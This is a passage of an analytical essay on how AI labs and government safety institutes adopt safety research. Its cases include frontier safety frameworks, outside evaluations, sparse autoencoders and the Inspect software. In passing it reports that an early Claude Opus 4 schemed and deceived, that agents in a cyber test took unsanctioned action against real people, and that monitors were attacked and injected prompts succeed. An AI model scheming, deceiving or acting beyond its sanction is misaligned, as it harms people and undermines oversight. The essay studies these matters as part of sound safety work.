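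OpenAI built a system to detect training that grades a model's chain of thought (CoT), ran it on past training runs, and found that it had done such grading by accident. Its staff then looked for damage and found no clear sign of any. Before publishing, they shared a draft with Redwood Research, which responded in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models not to mention alarming goals. The tests might miss this, because a model could stop mentioning such goals without its reasoning becoming harder to read in other ways.

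The percentages in the table are a poor measure of harm for the same reason. A grader does no damage if its scores don't depend on the reasoning it is shown, but it might do a lot if it consistently gives lower scores to one rare kind of thought. Anthropic thinks its own error plausibly affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing anything down, but doesn't know how much.

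The norm has reached production use, since it governs how labs train the models they sell, but labs follow it inconsistently. OpenAI adopted it on its own. Other labs might have adopted it later, and the evidence that they did so because of the position paper is circumstantial.

### Outside evaluations by METR and Apollo Research

METR is a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help and reviews labs' claims about risk. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models scheme, that is, deceive people to pursue their own goals. Neither can test an unreleased model unless the lab provides access, so the lab is involved from the start. They produce test results and written judgements, some of which appear in system cards.

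Third-party assessments may take up little space in system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more than 130 pages long, and its contents list shows a separate section for these assessments that fits on a single page. The section's length doesn't measure their influence, because an evaluator can publish its results elsewhere and a lab can act on a result that fills one sentence.

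The best-known case in which safety research may have changed a lab's decision concerns Claude Opus 4. In its May 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against deploying it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. It did not release the early version, which matched Apollo's advice, but labs test many early versions that they never intend to release. To conclude that Apollo changed Anthropic's decision, we would need to know what Anthropic had planned before it saw the results, and whether its own tests would have led it to make the same fixes.

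Changes to a lab's documents are easier to show. In a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) describes sending a draft to METR and an internal review team, then editing it in response. Anthropic also let METR read the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether removing them was appropriate.

A reviewer with this much access can also disagree in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so the review could not affect that launch, but it could still influence how Anthropic argues its next case, or how much other people believe it.

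Outside review has also helped by accident. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for security tests in which its models had unexpectedly had access to the internet. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering records that METR had requested. They revealed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

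Apollo has moved closer to joint research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model behaves well only because it expects a reward. Six of its eight authors work at Apollo and two at OpenAI, which published the work on its blog. This brings the method to lab staff's attention immediately, but publication alone doesn't mean that OpenAI uses the method to make decisions.

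A lab could run most of these tests itself, and some would say its staff are better placed to do so because they know the model. But it can't produce a judgement from someone with less to gain from the launch. The counterfactual value of METR and Apollo therefore depends largely on how independent they are and whether they can publish conclusions the lab dislikes. METR's review of the February report suggests that METR can sometimes publish such conclusions.

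### Frontier safety frameworks

In a frontier safety framework, a lab might promise to put stronger filters on a model and better protect its weights once the model can significantly help a science graduate make a biological weapon. The lab makes this promise before it has a finished model that it is eager to sell.

METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had done so, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The only source cited here for METR's role is METR itself, but the policies are public, so companies clearly adopted something like its idea.

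This is the clearest of the five cases in which an outside group's idea spread across the industry. The first company adopted it within months. A company can write a policy without redesigning a model, and governments encouraged adoption by asking companies for policies at the summit. Laws now also require some developers to have a framework. Without METR, labs would probably still have written rules about dangerous models, but it seems less likely that so many would have used the same basic structure.

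The frameworks influence what labs do before a release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a set of tests for dangerous capabilities as "mandated by" the company's policy. OpenAI reported that when it launched o3 and o4-mini, an internal advisory group compared the results with the company's framework and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three tracked areas. A framework may also have helped get the Gemini probes into production. These examples show labs using frameworks to decide which questions to ask, but none shows a lab cancelling a launch it would otherwise have gone ahead with.

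Some AI companies have published safety policies that leave out main elements of such a policy. METR found that all twelve policies mention safeguards for released models, but only nine define capability thresholds and only eight say when the company would stop developing a model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit, examined all twelve policies in much more detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each policy against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. They also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing policy on every criterion.

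| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, for example who can overrule a launch | 20% | 75% |

AI companies could close the gap in governance without a scientific breakthrough, since other industries already have risk officers and internal audits. Yet the median AI company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Analysing risk is harder, and even a company that copied all the best practices would score only 39% on it. Stelling and colleagues also found a lot of vague wording, such as promises to act "as appropriate", which makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its promises.

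Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written commitments against a demanding standard, which SaferAI had largely proposed itself. A company can do more or less than it promises, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that it does 18% of what safety requires.

Anthropic, the top scorer, did less than its documents suggested. From May 2025 it released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 the classifiers weren't running on contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026 and, according to the article on Webull, had found no evidence of misuse. Anyone who had read only the policy and the system cards would have put this safeguard at the highest level of use.

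Companies can also weaken their frameworks after adopting them. Stelling and colleagues noticed that some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. They warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could all lower their standards together. In December 2025, Anthropic's policy still contained conditions for halting the development and release of a model. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor news report that month, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

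There is a serious argument for this change. If one careful company pauses and the others carry on, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the pause may achieve little. But a company is most tempted to break a promise to pause when its rivals are close behind, which is also when outsiders most need it to keep that promise. A company that promises to pause only if it has a comfortable lead is committing to much less.

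Anthropic kept the parts of its framework that restricted it less. It still tests its models and now publishes regular risk reports, which is how we know about several of the lapses described above. But about two and a half years after first adopting a framework, it dropped the part that could have restricted it most, the commitment to stop when a test goes badly. The existence of twelve frameworks is therefore much less reassuring than it looks for a theory of change that depends on labs stopping.

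### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who produced it | Time to first documented use | Highest level documented | Would labs have got there alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind staff | About three and a half years | Production use | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic's fellows and staff, and separate outside teams | Weeks at most | Production use | Almost certainly |
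| Norm on written reasoning | OpenAI staff, then researchers from several labs and outside | None, since it began in a lab | Production use, with lapses | OpenAI did; others perhaps later |
| Outside evaluations | METR and Apollo | None, since labs arrange the tests | Changes to labs' reports, and possibly to a release | The tests mostly, the independence no |
| Frameworks | METR | Months | Part of how labs decide on releases | In part |

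In at least four of the five cases, people inside a lab helped create the research or arranged for outsiders to do it. In none of the five did a university team build a technique on its own, send it to a lab it had no connection with, and see it go into production. Many project plans assume this route, including the one for the imaginary monitor. Tan's team came closest, but Anthropic had its own version of the technique.

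The research that labs adopted also tended to be easy to use or to give them something they wanted for other reasons. RLHF helped sell products, and inoculation prompting requires little more than adding a sentence to each training example. Labs were less dependable when following the research meant holding back. They accidentally broke the rule on written reasoning, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

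All five cases are well known because labs took up the research, so these patterns might be misleading. Suppose that labs adopt 5 of every 200 outside techniques. Those five will appear in system cards, company blogs and the news, while the other 195 will leave behind only a paper. Someone who studied only the five could learn what adopted techniques look like, but not that the adoption rate was 2.5%. They also might not learn why labs adopted those five, since many of the other 195 could have been cheap and useful too.

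Some successes are also hidden, either because lab staff don't know where a method came from or because training details are commercially valuable. But researchers usually tell people when they hear that a lab is using their work, and have little to announce when they hear nothing, so the reported cases probably make adoption look more common than it is.

Much of the detail above, good and bad, comes from Anthropic, which publishes long reports on its own mistakes. This creates another distortion, because a lab that never checked whether its graders could see a model's reasoning, or never published the answer, would seem to have made fewer mistakes.

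## Why does safety research go unused?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood suggested that labs might not use a safety technique because they don't care enough, because it is too inconvenient, or because it makes their model worse than their rivals'. But he was answering a question about techniques that already worked, and he assumed the labs had heard of them.

Safety research may go unused because it isn't good enough, or because it works but requires more resources or effort than an organisation's managers will commit. A lab may also already have a technique but fail to apply it where it matters, or the people who could use a result may never hear of it because another lab didn't publish it. These explanations can overlap, but a researcher needs to tell them apart, because a better paper won't help a lab that already has the technique and forgot to use it.

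### Research that didn't work well enough

In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team announced that it would work less on sparse autoencoders, a tool for looking inside language models. The team and many other researchers had put a great deal of effort into the tool.

The internal numbers that a probe reads rarely mean anything to a person one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a token's numbers as a mixture of a few patterns from a very large dictionary, which in some of the team's versions held 131,000. Its training keeps two quantities low at once:

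Loss = error in rebuilding the original numbers + λ × number of patterns in use

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours using few patterns. Researchers hoped each pattern would match one concept, such as violence or computer code, so they could see which concepts a model was using.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model to check the patterns against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested the autoencoders on a practical task, spotting prompts from users who wanted help with something harmful. They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model, and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safety training. Other prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a nasty sentence. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with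 jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

The team expected the autoencoders to do better on these unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the model's numbers, so it can pick up accidental features of the training examples. A probe that may use only a few readable patterns should be less likely to.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A probe that used a single autoencoder pattern couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 patterns did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. When a linear probe was given their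 reconstructions instead of the original numbers, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders were useful for finding mistakes in the data. One of the best patterns for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected flaws like this before the comparison, which probably also helped the linear probe, so the results may be slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

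Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed course for this test alone. Other groups had reported poor results using autoencoders to make models forget things or to steer their behaviour, and the few clear successes were mostly in niche settings.

Sam Marks, another researcher in the field, objected that the test didn't measure what the team thought it did. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that cope better with unfamiliar prompts. In his view, the test was really of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and if they don't, that counts against interpretability in general rather than autoencoders in particular. The team had already said it was unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should do better. But one member replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that a large performance gap suggested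 the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

The team later qualified its decision without reversing it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released a new set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models because of "a surge of recent work" that used them to study how models produce complex behaviour. The accompanying post, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, confirmed that fundamental research on these tools was still a low priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described autoencoders as powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but recommended building a dataset instead to study something already identified.

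Later research has not settled the matter. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, suggests that good and bad results can both be right because the studies differ in which of a model's activations they use, how they combine them across a prompt, and what they compare the autoencoder with. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, for example, the autoencoders' apparent advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also draw on the whole prompt.

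The lab was right not to use autoencoders for monitoring prompts. The same test had shown that probes, which need little compute, worked well, and Smith and colleagues expected labs to find many uses for them. Within a year, Google had put probes into Gemini, and János Kramár, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. Anyone counting unused safety research would list autoencoders as a failure of adoption, although the lab had tested them carefully and found something better.

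The team regretted not running such a test sooner. It spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and judged progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activations from a few patterns. The team says this taught it little about what autoencoders were useful for. An outside team can avoid the same mistake by comparing its technique early with the simplest alternative, on a task that a lab needs done.

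### Methods that ask a lot of an organisation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it. A company writes down its main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and explains how the evidence supports each one.

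The main claim in a chatbot's safety case might be that it won't give anyone significant help with a nerve agent. That could rest on smaller claims, such as that the university team's monitor catches most such requests and that every request passes through the monitor. The team can supply evidence for the first of these, but only the lab can support the second, and someone there has to check it again whenever engineers add a new way of reaching the model. A safety case might have exposed the gap in Anthropic's weapons filters, which didn't cover contractors' conversations, but only if somebody had been responsible for keeping the case up to date.

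The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the adoption of safety cases as "limited" and "inconsistent". Several leading developers do mention safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks. Some use one, or an analysis they consider equivalent, to justify their safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

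Most companies rely on a looser combination of tests and judgement. They run evaluations, compare the results with the thresholds in their frameworks, ask experts whether the safeguards are adequate, and publish some of this in a system card or risk report. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their practices. Most of them combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference in practice. Even leading firms often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

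This is much easier for a company to keep up than a full safety case. If an evaluation fails, whoever runs that safeguard has to respond, but a failed claim in a safety case can undermine the argument for the whole product. A company can also revise a framework when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Safety engineers have criticised even the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that these cases are meant to justify releasing a model the lab has already built. The evidence in them is mostly that testers couldn't find anything wrong with the model. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and firing birds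 into it is only one of many later checks.

If Feakins and colleagues are right, a real safety case would involve far more of the lab than its safety team. The staff who choose the training data would have to consider whether to limit what the model learns about weapons. Before approving a new design, managers would have to ask whether it would make the model's reasoning harder to read. People would also have to watch for problems after release and revise the argument if they found any. Without this work, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision the company has already made. They see the same worry in AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases damage people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

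The University of York researchers examined published research, not the labs' internal work, and their argument depends on how similar AI is to older technology. Engineers know a good deal about how turbine blades crack, but nobody can predict from a model's training data whether it will deceive its users, so an AI safety case has to rely more on tests. Bengio and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI. Safety cases have a long record in other industries, but no lab has yet shown that a full one makes a frontier model safer. Some of the labs' reluctance may therefore be reasonable doubt. A researcher who wants a lab to adopt safety cases still has to explain who would do the work, particularly at labs with few safety staff.

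### Measures that labs knew but didn't apply

In May 2026, specialists met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people contributed to the resulting document, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practices. This conclusion is more credible because it doesn't suit researchers who want funding for new methods or companies that failed to use existing ones. But "many" is vague, and it is much easier to identify the right precaution after an incident than before it.

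The claim also fits some dangers better than others. For AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the Singapore contributors consider the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. For models that anyone can download and modify, they still want researchers to find reliable ways to remove dangerous abilities. Even where labs use existing defences, the protection is far from complete. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who hide a malicious instruction in the material a model reads, a common kind of attack, succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts.

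Anthropic's recent lapses are good examples of known measures that failed in practice. They involved its weapons filters, what its graders could see, and internet access in its security tests. Cutting off a test machine from the internet, for instance, is ordinary computer security.

A better filter invented at a university would not have made any of these failures less likely, because Anthropic needed someone to check that its existing measures were working everywhere. Its remedies in the summer of 2026, such as new controls on what graders see and a wider search of its records, were mostly checks of this kind. They take staff time and management attention but don't depend on a scientific discovery.

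The sequence of events suggests that an incident can speed up adoption, at least when the lab knows the fix and its own staff can implement it. But Anthropic might have made some of these changes anyway, and one incident doesn't reliably prevent the next. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that graders had seen its models' reasoning, and in August it reported the same of newer models. The newer models may have been partly trained before Anthropic discovered the first error, so the second report doesn't prove that it failed to learn from the first.

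A lab also has to notice an incident before it can respond, and Anthropic found one of its own incidents by accident. If nobody notices an incident, or the lab keeps it private, competitors face no pressure from it to check their own systems.

Labs sometimes act before anything has gone wrong. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A threshold a lab sets in advance can create some of the urgency of an incident, as Nanda argued about his "managed crises". But this works only for dangers the lab has chosen to test for, and companies have kept their voluntary promises unevenly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which companies did best on commitments to label AI-generated content and worst on securing their models' weights.

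The period after an incident may be a good time for outside researchers to offer a finished tool, because managers are looking for one then. The lab will still usually first choose a measure its engineers already understand. A university team that wants to prevent lapses like Anthropic's might do more good with software that tests whether a monitor is switched on than with another monitor.

### Results that stayed inside a lab

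Research can also go unused because the people who need it never see it. The most detailed account is *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay by a participant in the MATS research programme. The writer gathered statements from current and former lab employees and was confident that labs keep some safety research to themselves, but much less confident about why.

Accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort against practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm, and Gao a much smaller field. Gao also warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure.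 Steven Adler, another former employee, met resistance when he wanted to publish work that drew attention to extreme risks. A former policy researcher found it especially hard to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

Managers at Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to an April 2025 *Financial Times* report. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy, saying their company publishes safety research even at some commercial cost. But they said some work goes unpublished, partly because writing a good paper takes time away from other work.

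Labs have many innocent reasons for not publishing. A small engineering improvement may not be worth a paper, and a detailed account of how to defeat a released model's safeguards would help attackers. Less innocently, a company might keep a technique secret so that it can advertise the safest model, or because publication would lead critics to ask why the company isn't using something it considers too expensive. The essay gives no documented case of a lab withholding a technique to avoid that criticism.

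This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a handful of people, several of them anonymous. One of the Anthropic conversations took place in 2023. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk, and current employees have reasons to be discreet. The statements are good evidence that some safety work stays private, but they don't show how much, or whether any of it would have prevented serious harm at another lab.

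In a larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They classified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. The companies' safety papers were mostly about training and testing models before release, with little on what happens once people use them.

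To measure that gap, Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for topics such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered these topics, compared with 6% of the universities'. Commercial secrecy alone doesn't easily explain such similar shares, since universities have no chatbot sales to protect. But universities can't see the records of how people use chatbots, which makes many such studies difficult for them.

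The number of published papers also fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. That fits the reports of tighter publication rules, but the company was also moving staff from pure research to Gemini, and publication counts don't distinguish papers a lab held back from research it never did.

The method has other limits. Strauss and colleagues found topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed relevant papers that used different words. They didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they left out system cards, where labs often describe the safeguards on their products. Only four papers in their database dealt with moderating or filtering a model's inputs and outputs, though system cards show that labs do far more of this work.

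The university team's monitor belongs to this poorly documented kind of work. If the team searches the literature and finds almost nothing, it may spend two years building something that three labs already have. It could also drop a useful project because it wrongly assumes the labs have finished it. Repeating a lab's secret work can still be useful, since a public version can help companies that have nothing similar and gives everyone an independent check. But the team would need a different theory of change, with a smaller lab as the user.

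Lab staff do share some results informally. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the essay's author that breakthroughs tend to spread by word of mouth, which probably works best between labs in the same city. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The public description of that agreement doesn't mention sharing techniques for fixing them.

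## What do AI Safety Institutes use, and does it change what labs do?

A university team with no contacts at a frontier lab could take its monitor to an AI Safety Institute instead. This would make a model safer only if the institute used the team's work and a lab then changed something in response.

Suppose the institute has a 30% chance of testing the monitor and recommending it, and a lab has a 40% chance of acting on the recommendation. The chance of deployment is then 12%, slightly more than the 10% in the earlier example, where the team went straight to the lab. If the two routes were independent, a team that tried both would succeed about 21% of the time. They aren't quite independent, because a lab that rejected the monitor for its false alarms would probably reject it again when a government recommended it.

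### What the British institute takes from outside

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments evidence about advanced AI. Its staff test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well the models act without supervision, and whether their safeguards hold. AISI says it spent thousands of hours building its own test suites. An outside team that offers another general test of hacking ability is therefore competing with tests the institute already owns and understands.

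AISI has taken in a lot of outside knowledge by hiring the people who have it. It reports that its early recruits included senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. New employees bring methods that nobody has written up and, unlike a paper, can adapt them when a test fails. But outsiders can see almost none of this uptake, and it helps a theory of change only if the researcher is willing to join the institute.

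For everyone else, the best guide to what the institute wants is the series of calls and agendas that AISI has published.

| Date | Announcement | What the institute was looking for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Call for submissions to an invitation-only conference | Ways to design and carry out frontier safety frameworks |
| October 2024 | Grants of up to £200,000 | Research on systemic safety, with 20 awards the following April |
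| November 2024 | Bounty | New tests of dangerous capabilities, and scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent |
| May 2025 | Research agenda | Technical solutions to the AI risks it considers most pressing |
| February 2026 | First Alignment Project grants | Research on AI alignment |
| October 2026 | Statement on best practice | The technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need |

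With the bounty, the institute came closest to buying finished research, because it wanted tests it could run. It has also paid for answers to particular questions, for example by funding the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work. Other projects are collaborations, such as its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data.

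The institute's choice of models also affects which tests it can use. In its first year, AISI focused on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. An evaluation that every leading model already passes is no use for testing such systems, even if a paper shows that it separates small open models well.

Demand can also change quickly. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. By October it had tightened the security of its test environment and described the work that remained. The institute now has an urgent and public reason to want better ways to contain agents during tests, so a researcher who has one also has a user for it.

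The university team is in a more awkward position. In July 2026 the institute published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Its staff were looking for ways to make those monitors fail. A new monitor doesn't help them do that, but a set of attacks that reliably fool monitors might. The same two years of research could produce either, so the team would benefit from deciding early which user it has in mind.

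### Funding the Alignment Project

AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with a coalition of partners. In February 2026, AISI announced the fund's first grants, to 60 projects, and said that new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. That is an average of at most £450,000 per project, and less if the partners have kept some money for later rounds.

Funding these 60 projects shows that the institute thinks the questions are worth asking and that the applicants might answer them. It doesn't show that a government has adopted safety research, because the institute chose the projects before their results existed. 59 of the 60 could produce excellent papers that nobody acts on.

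Labs are the natural users of much alignment research, even when an institute funds it. If a grantee finds a way to train models that makes them less likely to deceive people, the institute can check the finding and press labs to try it, but only a lab can train a product with it. The grant does make it more likely that someone in government will read the result, which gets the research to "known" on the five-level ladder of use. A few projects may go further if the institute's own testers need what they produce.

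When funders assess each other's grantees, they should be careful not to treat a grant as evidence that someone will use the research. A charity might take the institute's grant as proof that the institute will use it, while the institute assumes that the labs will. Both may be right to fund the research, but neither has evidence that anyone will use it. The grants are also too recent to settle the question, since the projects have had only months to produce anything.

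### The American centre and its counterparts

The American institute's remit leans more towards national security and trade. When it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, the US Department of Commerce told it to develop and run evaluations with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, among others. The department also wanted it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

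By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from across the government can take part, and the centre's agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings. The centre also compares American models with foreign ones. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and later worked with the British institute on a similar assessment of Kimi K3, another open model.

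An outside researcher has a reasonable chance of interesting the centre in a better test for cyberattacks or biological weapons. But if its staff then run the test in a classified setting, the researcher may never find out. NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also announced a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, which may give outside researchers a more visible way to contribute.

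The centre has few staff and little money for putting anyone's research to use. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre then stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking about this in August. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that politicians could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

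The centre was renamed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The institutes' new names don't reliably show what research they will use. The first American renaming came with a lot of rhetoric against regulation, but the centre went on testing for much the same cyber, biological and chemical risks, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out. The British change from "Safety" to "Security" signalled a focus on crime and national security, and much of what AISI has published since is about cyberattacks. But it has also published research on whether chatbots misinform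 voters and how to stop models flattering their users, and it announced the first Alignment Project grants a year after the change. A researcher who studies deceptive models could plausibly approach the British institute. The American centre would be more likely to listen if the deception involved a military or criminal threat.

Similar bodies exist elsewhere, including the EU AI Office, which also has legal powers over labs. The European Union belongs to an international network with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network had just completed its first guidance on best practice when its members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI (2026). A testing method included in such guidance could reach all ten members at once. For now their methods differ, and Raconteur, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic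 have complained about inconsistency between the British and American tests.

### Inspect

In the best-documented case of adoption involving an institute, outside groups took up the institute's work rather than the reverse. In spring 2024 the British institute released Inspect, its software for evaluating AI models, for anyone to use and modify.

Testing whether a model can break into a practice computer network, for example, requires giving the model instructions and tools, running the test many times under the same conditions, recording each step, and scoring the results so that models can be compared fairly. Inspect handles these tasks, leaving the evaluator to design the test. The institute later added a collection of ready-made evaluations, now more than 200, and tools for sandboxes, which are sealed environments where a model can run code without reaching real systems.

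METR depends heavily on Inspect. It has built its own system for running evaluations on top of Inspect and contributes code to it. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. This is a first-hand account of regular use, though AISI chose to publish it in its own announcement.

In June 2026, the institute announced the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the infrastructure a serious evaluator needs. It covers how to contain untrusted code, control and audit access to companies' models, and run very large open models on a supercomputer. The institute says that every team attempting serious evaluation has been building this infrastructure from scratch. It also reports that other governments, which it doesn't name, have adopted Inspect, and that more than 240 people have contributed to the main software.

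The announcement lists no frontier lab among Inspect's users, although its creator, JJ Allaire, says he built it partly for labs. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention Inspect in their September 2025 accounts of working with the institutes either. Lab engineers may well use it, since anyone can download it without telling the institute, but this evidence doesn't show that they do. Inspect does reach labs indirectly, because METR and Apollo Research use it to test labs' models, and some of the results go into system cards.

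Outside researchers can make an evaluation easier to adopt by writing it for Inspect, because an institute or METR can then run it without rebuilding it first. AISI's *Evals*, a register of tests that run in Inspect, includes many from universities and companies. One is PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. Being on the register removes one reason not to try a test, but it doesn't mean that AISI relies on the test when it examines a new model.

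### Apollo's three-month trial

Organisations rarely explain publicly why they adopted one research tool over another, but Apollo Research did in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. The post was published before the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

Apollo already had a working, lightweight framework for its own tests, which it had developed over about a year and used to run tens of thousands of samples. It expected that moving its existing evaluations to Inspect would take perhaps weeks, and that it would then have to find and fix new bugs. Apollo would also lose control over the software's design, including which features to add next. Inspect didn't check data types as strictly as Apollo's framework did, and as a general tool it might be clumsier for Apollo's particular needs.

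Inspect appealed to Apollo mainly because groups like Apollo were all solving the same problems separately. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its evaluations into its partners' formats. If everybody chose Inspect, most of that work would disappear, so Inspect's value to Apollo depended on how many other groups adopted it. This also gave Apollo a reason to publish an encouraging post.

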